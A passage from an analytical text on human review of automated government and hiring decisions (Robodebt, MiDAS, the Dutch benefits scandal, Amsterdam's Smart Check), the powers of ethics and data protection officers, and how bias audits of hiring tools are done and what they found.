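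Restoring officer review of each debt would have helped only if officers could reject the averaging method. An officer who just checked the arithmetic would have approved the woman's debt, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal overturned individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The government accepted each decision without appealing, but kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019. Case review helped the people who appealed, but nobody with power over the scheme acted on the flaw their cases shared.

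Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. The software searched claims for discrepancies and sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If they didn't reply in time, it could automatically find them guilty of fraud, and they then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. In these cases, no employee had to see the evidence before the accusation. A claimant's main protection was an appeal, which many didn't know they needed to make.

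MiDAS is unusual because the agency later checked the system's fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and counted those involving staff separately. The software made about 40,000 findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had some involvement in roughly 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong.

The lower figure suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled clearer cases. Even so, the agency falsely accused almost 10,000 people after an employee had been involved, and many laws and policies would count those cases as having human oversight. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

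### The Dutch benefits scandal, where staff did look

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Employees manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these employees received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

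The employee was supposed to decide whether the application was correct. He could read it and ask the parents for documents, and the authority could stop their payments in the meantime. But he could not check whether the model had flagged the family for a good reason. If the model had flagged them partly because of nationality, he would see only that they were rated as risky, and would start looking for missing paperwork.

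He also had little power over the consequences. The authority took an all-or-nothing approach, which the courts upheld for years. Parents who had received €10,000 and could not prove that they had paid €300 of their own share might have to repay the full €10,000. A reviewer who correctly identified a small mistake could therefore ruin the family.

The model was only part of the problem. Many parents fell under suspicion because officials investigating a childminding agency treated all its customers as possible fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. Better software would not have saved families from the repayment rule, and better reviewers would have helped only if they had been able to refuse to apply it. In 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers wrote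 in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow the advice.

What a government should do next depends on whether human review was absent or nominal. Where software decides alone, as in most of Robodebt and MiDAS, the government can add a reviewer with time and authority. The Dutch system already had a human reviewer, who needed the reasons for the score and the power to impose a proportionate repayment. In both Australia and the Netherlands, though, the worst errors were in the rules, which were for ministers, lawyers and judges to change.

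### Reports with invented references

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment on Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

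This error should have been easy to catch. Checking that a reference exists requires no knowledge of welfare policy, and at five minutes each, an official could check 140 references in less than 12 hours. Both Deloitte and the department had people who could have done this before publication. But each could assume the other had done it, and a reader interested in the recommendations has little reason to look up the footnotes.

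In November 2025 *The Independent*, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a Deloitte plan for the province's health workforce also cited research papers that did not exist. The province had paid almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Journalists and academics found these mistakes because the reports were public, whereas internal briefings for ministers don't get this scrutiny.

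### AI summaries of public consultations

The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built Consult, which uses a language model to find themes in consultation replies and sort the replies by theme. In a 2025 test, Consult processed more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and officials checked its work. The government reported that the results were nearly identical to those of human coders. Later that year, it said that Consult had sorted over 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

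Comparing the software with human coders is a good test, and few of the agencies in this section ran a similar test before they began. But high agreement is easiest to reach on common arguments. Suppose six of 2,000 replies point out that a licensing rule would leave an island without a clinic, and the software files them under "cost". If it sorts the rest correctly, it is 99.7% accurate, but the minister never learns about the island. Officials need to look for rare arguments, for example by reading a random sample of replies before they see the software's themes.

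If the experts had checked all 50,000 replies in 22 hours, they would have spent less than two seconds on each, so they must have checked a sample or looked mainly at the themes. That may be enough to show that the themes are sound, but not that every reply was sorted correctly.

In an earlier test, in 2024, Australia's corporate regulator asked assessors to score summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry without telling them that some came from AI. The human summaries got 81% of the available points and the AI summaries 47%. The regulator used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and only five submissions, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The method is still worth copying because the assessors judged whether each summary was useful for the inquiry, not just whether it matched someone else's.

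### Amsterdam's abandoned fraud model

Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check before relying on it, then abandoned it. The model was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved closer investigation, with staff making the final decision. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* documented its history. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so developers adjusted the training data to correct this.

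In 2023 the city tested the adjusted model on real applications for three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those with problems. The city ended the project that year.

The city found this by comparing error rates between groups. Caseworkers could not have found it by reviewing the flagged applications one at a time. The city had also decided in advance to run a pilot, so it could stop without admitting to a scandal.

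### Which cases reach an inquiry

The best-documented failures of review are unusual, because parliaments and royal commissions investigate schemes that have already harmed thousands of people. If 100 agencies have staff review a tool's recommendations and three fail disastrously, inquiries will find that review failed in all three. Nobody will investigate the other 97, where staff may have corrected the software every day, or approved everything and been lucky that it was accurate.

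The statistical studies may be biased in the opposite direction, because agencies that open their records to researchers may be better run than those that don't. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for disclosing its software fault and say that such faults are common but rarely disclosed. Inquiries can therefore explain how review fails, and studies like theirs can show that it sometimes works, but neither can establish how often it fails. To find that out, a government would have to draw a random sample of ordinary decisions from many agencies and have independent officials decide them again.

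## The ethics officer: duties, powers and evidence

An employer that wants to catch a biased tool before relying on it, as Amsterdam did, has to make someone responsible for doing so. That person may be a compliance officer, a data protection officer, a head of responsible AI or a chief AI officer, and these roles have very different powers.

### From equal opportunity staff to chief AI officers

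American employers appointed people to oversee fairness in hiring long before they used hiring software. Large military contractors created equal opportunity posts after President Kennedy's 1961 affirmative action order, as Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly recount in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Federal rules later required contractors to put a named employee in charge of affirmative action, with "authority, resources, support of and access to top management".

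Compliance officers became common after 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines gave companies a financial reason to employ them. Under the guidelines, a judge fines a convicted company a multiple of a base fine, within a range that depends on the company's "culpability score". The score starts at 5, which means a fine of one to two times the base. An effective compliance programme with a senior person in charge takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. Amendments in 2004 added that whoever runs the programme from day to day should have direct access to the board.

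Germany has required many companies to have a data protection officer since the 1970s, and in 2018 the GDPR extended the requirement to much of the EU's public and private sector.

Technology companies began hiring people to deal with the ethics of AI at about the same time. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call them "ethics owners" and trace their appointment to public scandals, such as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US presidential election and racial bias in facial recognition. Nearly all the ethics owners they interviewed said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed.

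In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 with a memorandum known as M-25-21, but kept the post. A White House fact sheet described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", a role quite different from a compliance officer's.

### What each post allows its holder to do

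| Post | Legal basis | Reports to | Protection from dismissal | Access to systems | Power to stop a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compliance officer | Mainly incentives, such as lower fines | Senior management, with access to the board | General laws against retaliation | Whatever the employer grants | Only if the employer grants it |
| EU data protection officer | GDPR, Articles 37–39 | Highest level of management | Employer may not dismiss the officer for doing the job | Legal right of access to personal data and its processing | None, but can advise and consult the regulator |
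| US federal chief AI officer | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Senior agency leaders | No special protection | Inventory of the agency's AI uses | Shared with the agency, plus a power to waive safeguards |
| Corporate AI ethics officer | Usually none | Varies | General employment law | Whatever the employer grants | Only if the employer grants it |

The data protection officer has the strongest formal guarantees. Article 37 of the GDPR requires one in public authorities (except courts acting in their judicial role) and in organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. Under Article 38, the employer must involve the officer early in anything that concerns personal data, provide resources, and must not instruct the officer on how to do the job. Under Article 39, the officer's tasks include advising the organisation, monitoring its compliance,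 advising on impact assessments and cooperating with the regulator.

The GDPR's rules on when an organisation must appoint a data protection officer leave a gap in hiring. A furniture maker that ranks applicants with software probably doesn't need one, because recruitment only supports its core activity. National law can go further, as Germany's does. A vendor that ranks millions of people for its customers almost certainly needs an officer, but that officer works for the vendor, not for the employers using its software.

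A data protection officer may hold another job in the organisation if the two don't conflict. In a 2023 case about the German company X-Fab Dresden, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that a conflict exists if the other job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A head of recruitment who chooses the hiring software therefore can't also be the data protection officer who checks it.

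Federal chief AI officers work under nearly the opposite arrangement. M-25-21 makes them responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. For "high-impact" uses, which include screening applicants for federal jobs, an agency must test the tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. If a tool doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. But the chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency has to report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, which provides some check, but it is still odd for an official who promotes AI to decide which safeguards a tool can do without.

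### One purchase, from inventory to suspension

A company wants to buy a tool that ranks résumés. Its recruiters have fallen behind, and the vendor promises to halve their screening time. No single law prescribes everything the company's ethics officer should do, but the job would look roughly like this.

He starts by listing the software the company already uses for hiring. He finds that its applicant tracking system rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than six months, and that nobody remembers who switched the filter on. Carers rejected by the filter would be left out even if the new product ranked applicants flawlessly, so he gets the filter turned off before he looks at the product.

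The next step is an impact assessment. In the EU, the GDPR requires one before an organisation uses software to systematically evaluate people for decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation must ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice. The assessment describes the data processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how the organisation will address them.

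To get evidence beyond the vendor's assurances, the ethics officer has the tool rank 700 old applications and compares the selection rates of men and women. He also picks 50 of the 500 lowest-ranked applications at random and has recruiters read them without seeing the ranks. If they think nine of the 50 deserved an interview, that suggests the tool ranked about 90 good candidates among the lowest 500, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

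The ethics officer has the most influence before the company signs the contract. The officer asks the vendor to hand over its bias tests, keep a record of every score, give notice before changing the model, allow an outside audit, and let the company switch the tool off without a penalty. The contract needs to require the vendor to hand over its bias tests because the plaintiffs suing Workday could not get that company's tests through the court.

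Then he trains the reviewers. A general warning about bias did little in the European experiment described earlier, so he has recruiters practise on old applications where the tool made a known mistake, and tells them the answer after each one. He also asks their manager to set a caseload that leaves time to read the résumés.

Once the hiring tool is running, the ethics officer checks the override logs every month. He can learn little from the override rate alone, so he looks at which applicants recruiters override the tool for, and whether they opened the résumé before agreeing with the tool. He can't use the logs to identify good applicants whom nobody considered, so he also keeps sending recruiters a small random sample of low-ranked applications.

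The ethics officer sorts complaints by cause to avoid repeating Robodebt's mistake of correcting individual cases while leaving the faulty rule in place. Three complaints from applicants who lost out after medical leave may stem from one fault that affects 200 people. He also makes sure that rejection letters mention the software, because applicants can't complain about a ranking they don't know exists.

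Finally, the ethics officer needs a way to suspend the tool. Before launch, he and the head of recruitment agree in writing on what would trigger a suspension, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain, or an unannounced change to the model. They also plan what the recruiters would do instead. Reading 700 applications by hand at five minutes each takes 58 hours. If nobody has that time, the head of recruitment will resist suspending the tool, even if the policy allows it.

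### What 161 studies found about support and authority

Few ethics officers work with this much cooperation, according to the largest review of research on the subject. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2018 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies, including engineers and designers as well as ethics specialists. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies used controlled experiments.

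The review does find progress. In studies from before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a volunteer who cared about it, or followed a public embarrassment. More recent studies describe specialised posts, regular tests and internal policies, and a few companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

Companies have created ethics job titles faster than they have supported the people who hold them. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give ethics work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Practitioners describe understaffed teams, short deadlines and burnout. They also lack training. Some practitioners in the studies tried to remove sex bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data, which doesn't work if other details reveal it, such as a women's football team on a résumé.

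Incentives favour speed, so people who want support for ethics work tend to argue for it in business terms, such as reputation, customer demand or legal risk. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained momentum once customers visibly asked for it. An employer that insists on seeing a vendor's bias tests may therefore help the vendor's ethics staff get the time to run them.

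Some researchers have proposed review boards for algorithms, like the committees that approve medical research, but the studies suggest that these boards are rare and often have no clear power over a product. In regulated fields, including human resources, companies also included fairness testing in their formal requirements but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Although 120 of the 161 studies mention a problem, the share of companies that have it may differ from three-quarters. Researchers tend to interview people who have something to say, and 130 of the studies included Americans while only nine included anyone in Asia. The review covers companies that develop AI, so it is better evidence about the vendor of a résumé-ranking tool than about the employer that buys it, whose ethics officer may know even less about how the model works. Five of the nine reviewers work at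 Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

### Why ethics staff rely on persuasion

Two earlier interview studies explain how an ethics officer can have colleagues' goodwill and still achieve little. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California. Many struggled to decide where ethics belonged in the hierarchy, since legal, policy, safety and research teams all had some claim to it. They also debated whether to report to a technical executive or to someone who deals with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. One defended the job by saying that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it. That argument is much weaker when a harm is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

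For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on or studied AI ethics. Most found product teams friendly. But product managers controlled the budget and the timetable, and an ethics worker who found a problem just before a launch could only try to persuade them to delay it. Academics had repeatedly criticised one company for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed.

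The interviewees had learned some ways around this. Early reviews went better, because a team could still change direction easily. One worker avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product". That approach could help the officer in the hiring example, up to a point. A filter that rejects carers arguably makes a product worse, but a tool that discriminates can still predict performance well, and then quality is no reason to change it.

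Numerical thresholds also helped, though not always in the right way. Engineers who tried fairness software asked whether they had to reach "80%" or "85%", and the ethics staff often had no good answer. In hiring, an officer can point to the four-fifths rule, but a vendor can then aim for that number instead of asking who the tool rejects and why.

Frequent reorganisations undid much of what persuasion had achieved. One intern had three bosses in three months. An officer who depends on personal relationships has to build new ones each time a colleague moves.

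Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for these interviews, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews may understate how bad things are because they leave out people who had been silenced, or overstate it because they leave out people who were content and saw no reason to talk.

People's professions and institutions can be obstacles, as well as commercial pressure. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from police work, research, charities and companies who were involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field believes in its purpose, yet their profession and institution affected which concerns they recognised as ethical problems, and some concerns were narrowed or put off. A well-meaning recruiter, lawyer and data scientist could all miss the carer whom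 the filter rejects, because each is looking for a different kind of mistake.

### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

Appointing an ethics officer can make other people less careful. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American product managers who used generative AI and surveyed 303 people in related jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. Some managers at large companies assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible use. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Ethics staff believe that product managers make the decisions, so each group may be waiting for the other.

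In the survey, 30% of respondents said they tested for fairness or bias and 25% said they audited their generative AI tools. Respondents were more likely to report these practices if they also reported committed leaders, a written policy or clear incentives. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to 14 times more likely under such conditions, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. The odds ratio for running audits with a written policy, compared with having none, is 2.2. If 20% of people without a policy ran audits, their odds would be 0.25 (20 to 80). The odds for people with a policy would then be 2.2 times that, or 0.55, which means about 35% of them ran audits, less than twice the share without a policy.

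The survey can't establish that policies cause audits, since the same people reported both, and a company that takes the subject seriously would probably have both. But it does cast doubt on whether an officer can manage alone. A manager can ask about a model's limitations in a few minutes, but an audit takes other people's time, which only senior management can commit.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how Jarvers, the AI governance officer at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related jobs, tried to share the work with them. He reduced the relevant parts of the EU AI Act to 14 requirements and ran a workshop in which the developers decided how to meet them. They gave priority to requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw requirements as box-ticking if they existed mainly to let someone verify compliance.

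That reaction could be a problem in hiring, because outsiders need override logs and records of rejected applicants to detect discrimination, even though these do little for the developer who has to build them. The officer may have to insist on requirements that his colleagues find pointless. The case covers one small company and its author studied his own work, so it offers a useful method to copy but little evidence about results.

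### How common the post is

The best count is for data protection officers. More than 700,000 organisations had registered one by 2023, according to research cited in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators. The figure counts organisations rather than officers, and an outside consultant can serve many organisations. An officer with 50 clients and 220 working days a year has a little over four days for each client, which would barely cover the impact assessment for one hiring tool.

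Figures for AI posts are less reliable because the titles have no fixed meaning. IBM, which sells AI, found in a 2025 survey that 26% of organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 11% two years earlier. A chief AI officer may work entirely on getting staff to use more AI, so the figure doesn't measure the share of organisations with someone in charge of ethics.

Who the ethics officer reports to may matter more than the officer's title. In the hiring example, an officer under the head of recruitment would have to criticise a system his own boss bought. An officer under the general counsel would have more distance from the purchase and a boss who worries about lawsuits. But lawyers have reason to keep bias tests confidential to protect the company, which leaves rejected applicants without that evidence. Direct access to the board avoids both problems if the board has time to listen.

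### Evidence from diversity staff

Few studies appear to have measured whether an ethics officer makes AI decisions fairer. The closest substitute is research on whether employers become more diverse after they put someone in charge of diversity.

Kalev and colleagues combined federal records on the workforces of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had introduced particular programmes. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between employers, such as a tradition of progressive management, do not affect the estimates. The table shows these estimates as numbers of managers per 1,000 at a typical employer, before it introduced each programme and with the programme in place.

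| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | 157 → 171 | 14 → 16 | 21 → 24 |
| Diversity committee | 230 → 262 | 14 → 18 | 20 → 22 |
| Diversity training | 194 → 194 | 17 → 16 | 22 → 23 |

Employers that appointed full-time diversity staff gained about 19 managers per 1,000 from these three groups. Training by itself had almost no effect, although the small fall for Black women was statistically significant.

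Other programmes often worked better where someone was responsible for results. Training raised white women's odds of being in management by about 7% where someone was responsible. Where nobody was, it reduced them by about 6%, though that estimate could be due to chance. Mentoring had no clear effect on Black women's odds where nobody was responsible, but raised them by about 35% where someone was. Black men didn't benefit in the same way, and mentoring may have helped them more where nobody was responsible.

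If this carries over to AI, the company in the example should not expect much from training its recruiters unless the ethics officer also follows up on what they do. But the results for combined programmes don't isolate the effect of an officer, because "responsible" in these comparisons could also mean an affirmative action plan or a committee. Employers also chose when to appoint someone. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might have hired a diversity manager and promoted more women in the same year, and comparing a workplace with itself over time would not separate the manager's effect from the chief executive's.

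The diversity manager also had an easier target to track, because the share of women in management is a single number that employers already reported to the government every year. An ethics officer has to watch for discrimination, wrong rejections, privacy breaches and any other problems the software causes, and nobody routinely counts the good applicants it turned away. The comparison between the two jobs is therefore strongest for tracking selection rates by group and asking managers to explain them.

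Committees did more for women than full-time staff did, perhaps because their members came from several departments and took the issue back to them. *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study by Kalev and Dobbin, followed more than 800 firms over three decades and similarly found that "paper" policies often backfired, while task forces and programmes led by managers worked well. An ethics officer might therefore achieve more by chairing a group that includes the head of recruitment than by giving that person a written policy.

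### What regulators found about data protection officers

The data protection officer is a closer match for the job itself, and many organisations are likely to give their existing officer responsibility for AI. In 2023, 25 European regulators examined how these officers worked in practice. The law firm A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) stresses the positive finding that most officers said they had the skills they needed, clear tasks and enough independence.

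The EDPB nonetheless lists problems that the law was supposed to prevent. Some organisations had not appointed an officer even though they had to. Others gave their officers too few resources, left them out of decisions, or assigned them other work that created a conflict of interest. Some officers did not report to top management, although Article 38 plainly requires it. The board suggested that officers keep evidence of any interference with their independence, which implies that the post is not secure everywhere.

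Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and the regulators worded theirs so that either the officer or the employer could fill it in. Employers have an incentive to tell a regulator that their officer is independent, so the favourable answers, though the majority, are weaker evidence than the admissions of problems. The regulators also did not compare organisations with and without an officer, so their results can't show whether having one reduces harm.

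If officers with a legal right to resources and independence sometimes get neither, a head of responsible AI whose powers come from a company policy has no reason to expect more.

### Is the post symbolic?

Critics charge that companies create these posts for show. Sociologists call it "decoupling" when a formal policy has little connection with what an organisation does. Deng and colleagues cite the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman, who showed that American employers responded to vague discrimination law by creating human resources procedures, and that courts accepted these as evidence of good faith even if the treatment of workers had not changed. Plitmann reviews this research in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* and calls "the apparent failure of diversity" one of its central findings. The sentencing guidelines create a similar incentive, because a company saves money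 by convincing a judge that its programme is effective.

Critics also point out that the officer depends on the employer for a salary, a budget and a career, and may miss a promotion for blocking a profitable tool. Defenders can reply that an insider hears about a purchase months before any regulator or data auditor would, when it is still easy to change, and the interviews support them. Outside pressure can also make up for some of the dependence. The studies in Deng's review repeatedly describe staff who got resources by pointing to a law that was about to apply. Officers are in a stronger position when they can object on legal grounds as well as ethical ones, so the strength of the post depends heavily on law that someone else enforces.

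A second complaint is that employers cut these teams when money is short. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, but the layoffs removed people who had worked directly with product designers.

The law can protect a post against this. When the German company Leistritz outsourced its data protection work and dismissed its internal officer in a restructuring, the officer sued. The GDPR forbids only dismissal for doing the job, which would not obviously cover a restructuring. German law goes further and allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that countries may offer this extra protection. AI ethics officers usually have neither protection, so the critics are largely right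 on this point about the post as it exists today.

The most serious criticism of the role is that the officer takes the blame without having any power. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to raise the alarm with nothing to protect him. Others said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google's AI ethics team in 2020 made headlines. An officer in this position resembles the worker in the "moral crumple zone", but can be blamed for a whole system rather than one case.

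European law partly addresses this charge by making the organisation, not its data protection officer, responsible for complying with the GDPR. That protects the officer from fines but doesn't help the applicant whom the tool rejected. A better answer is to give the officer the power to suspend a tool and enough staff to continue hiring without it. He would then deserve some of the blame if he saw a problem and did nothing.

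Outsiders can test whether a particular post is symbolic by asking what the officer has changed. Like a low override rate, a record with no refusals proves little, because a good officer who hears about purchases early may never need to refuse one. But the officer should be able to name a change they brought about, such as a filter switched off, a contract rewritten or a launch delayed for testing. If they can't name one after two years, the post is probably symbolic.

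## The data auditor: how an audit works and what audits have found

An ethics officer who finds that a hiring tool rejects too many women usually has to report this to the managers who bought the tool. A data auditor can come from outside the organisation and sometimes tell the public about such problems. How much this helps depends on who pays the auditor, who provides the data and who decides whether anyone else can read the results.

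### Who pays, who grants access and who can publish

| Type of audit | Who pays | Who grants access to the data | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The tool's owner or user | The same company | The same company |
| Commissioned | The tool's owner or user | The same company | Usually the client, unless a law requires publication |
| Regulatory | The public | The law | The regulator or public auditor |
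| Independent research | A university or research funder | The tool's owner, by agreement | The researchers, within the agreement |

An internal audit is the easiest to arrange, and the company can fix a fault before it harms many applicants. But the company can also hide the results. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm DLA Piper, suggests employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits. Privilege also kept Workday's bias tests from the people suing it.

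A commissioned auditor may have no stake in the tool but still wants the client to hire them again. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) cites air quality research that found regulated firms and outside auditors had reported false data. The paper found no proof of this in hiring, but the incentive is similar.

Regulators can demand records and publish without the company's consent. Independent researchers can usually publish too, but only if a company agrees to give them data. Bommasani and colleagues included their agreement with the vendor pymetrics in their paper. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. It could also end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the researchers would have had to stop using the data. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors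 from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU does for the largest online platforms.

Researchers can audit employers without asking permission by sending them invented applications. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. This method can show which applicants employers call back, but not whether software or a recruiter rejected the others.

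### India's independent data auditor

India has made the data auditor a statutory post. Under section 10 of its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the government can designate an organisation as a "Significant Data Fiduciary", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the personal data it handles. The organisation must then appoint an independent data auditor.

*DPDP Rules 2025* (Mali, 2025) reproduces the 2025 rules with a lawyer's commentary. Under rule 13, the organisation must carry out an impact assessment every 12 months, along with an audit of whether it follows the Act and the rules. Whoever does this work must send the Data Protection Board, the regulator, a report of "significant observations", a term the rules don't define. Rule 13 does not require anyone to publish the report. According to Mali, an organisation that breaches these duties risks a penalty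 of up to 1.5 billion rupees.

A separate part of rule 13 requires the organisation itself to check that its "algorithmic software" is not likely to put people's rights at risk. An auditor checking compliance with the rules would presumably ask whether it had. Mali thinks the duty covers discriminatory profiling. The wording only modestly supports this reading, because it lists software for hosting, displaying, storing and sharing personal data, among other things, but doesn't mention scoring or ranking people. The rights described in the government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), mostly concern consent and seeing, correcting and erasing data. An Indian auditor could therefore confirm that a company holds applicants' data lawfully without testing whether its tool rejects women more often than men.

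Many hiring tools may also fall outside the requirement. A vendor that ranks applicants on an employer's instructions may count only as a "data processor", because a data fiduciary is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The employer may be too small for the government to designate.

Nobody can yet judge how well these audits work, because the main rules do not take effect until 13 May 2027 (Sharma, 2026, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*). The government has since issued an order clarifying the audit obligations, which companies will have to read alongside rule 13 (India Briefing, 2026, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*). The Board that is to receive the reports was still "absent in fact" in August 2026 (Chaudhary, 2026, *India's Data Protection Board*).

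### An audit of two jobs

A bias audit uses simple arithmetic, but the auditor has to make several choices first. Suppose an employer uses one vendor's tool to recommend applicants for both warehouse and finance jobs, and hires an auditor to find out whether the tool disadvantages Black applicants.

The auditor first sets the scope. She will test one version of the tool over one year, and count an applicant as selected if the tool recommends them. The version matters because an update could make last year's results useless.

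Next she asks for the data, with a row for every application the tool scored, including the rejected ones. Each row needs the job, the date, the recommendation and the applicant's self-reported race. She compares the number of rows with the number of applications the employer received. If 300 are missing, an earlier filter may have removed them, and she needs to know whose they were.

She then calculates the selection rates and impact ratios.

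| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 340 of 600 (57%) | 340 of 600 (57%) | 1.00 |

If the auditor pools the jobs, the tool appears to treat Black and white applicants equally, but in finance it falls far below the four-fifths line. The tool recommended 40 fewer Black applicants for finance than it would have at the white rate, and 40 more for the warehouse. These gaps cancel out in the pooled figures, but the extra warehouse recommendations don't help Black applicants who applied only to finance.

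She uses the z-test to see whether chance could explain the finance result. The tool recommended 160 of the 400 finance applicants, or 40%, so

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 4.1

This is well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur about once in 22,000 audits. In the warehouse, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.86 and z is about 3.0. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap either, but the ratio is above 0.8, so the result does not count as adverse impact under the usual test.

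An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs separately will find large gaps in some of them by luck. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each job, she calculates the probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance (the p-value), then lists the jobs from the lowest p-value to the highest. With 100 jobs, the cut-off is 0.0005 for the first job on the list, 0.001 for the second, and so on up to 0.05. She finds the last job whose p-value is within its cut-off, and flags it and every job above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the jobs she flags should then be false alarms. The finance job has a p-value of about 0.00005, which is below even the lowest cut-off, so she would flag it.

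### What independent researchers found at pymetrics

The same pattern appears in real hiring data. Bommasani and colleagues examined 4.2 million applications that pymetrics assessed between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. The models recommended about 58% of applications.

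The results passed when pooled across positions. The tool recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
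| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction, the count for Black applicants would be 136 positions instead of 82. The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some of the affected positions drew many applicants. Results for women and men overall showed few problems, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. An audit that tested sex and race separately would miss some of that adverse impact.

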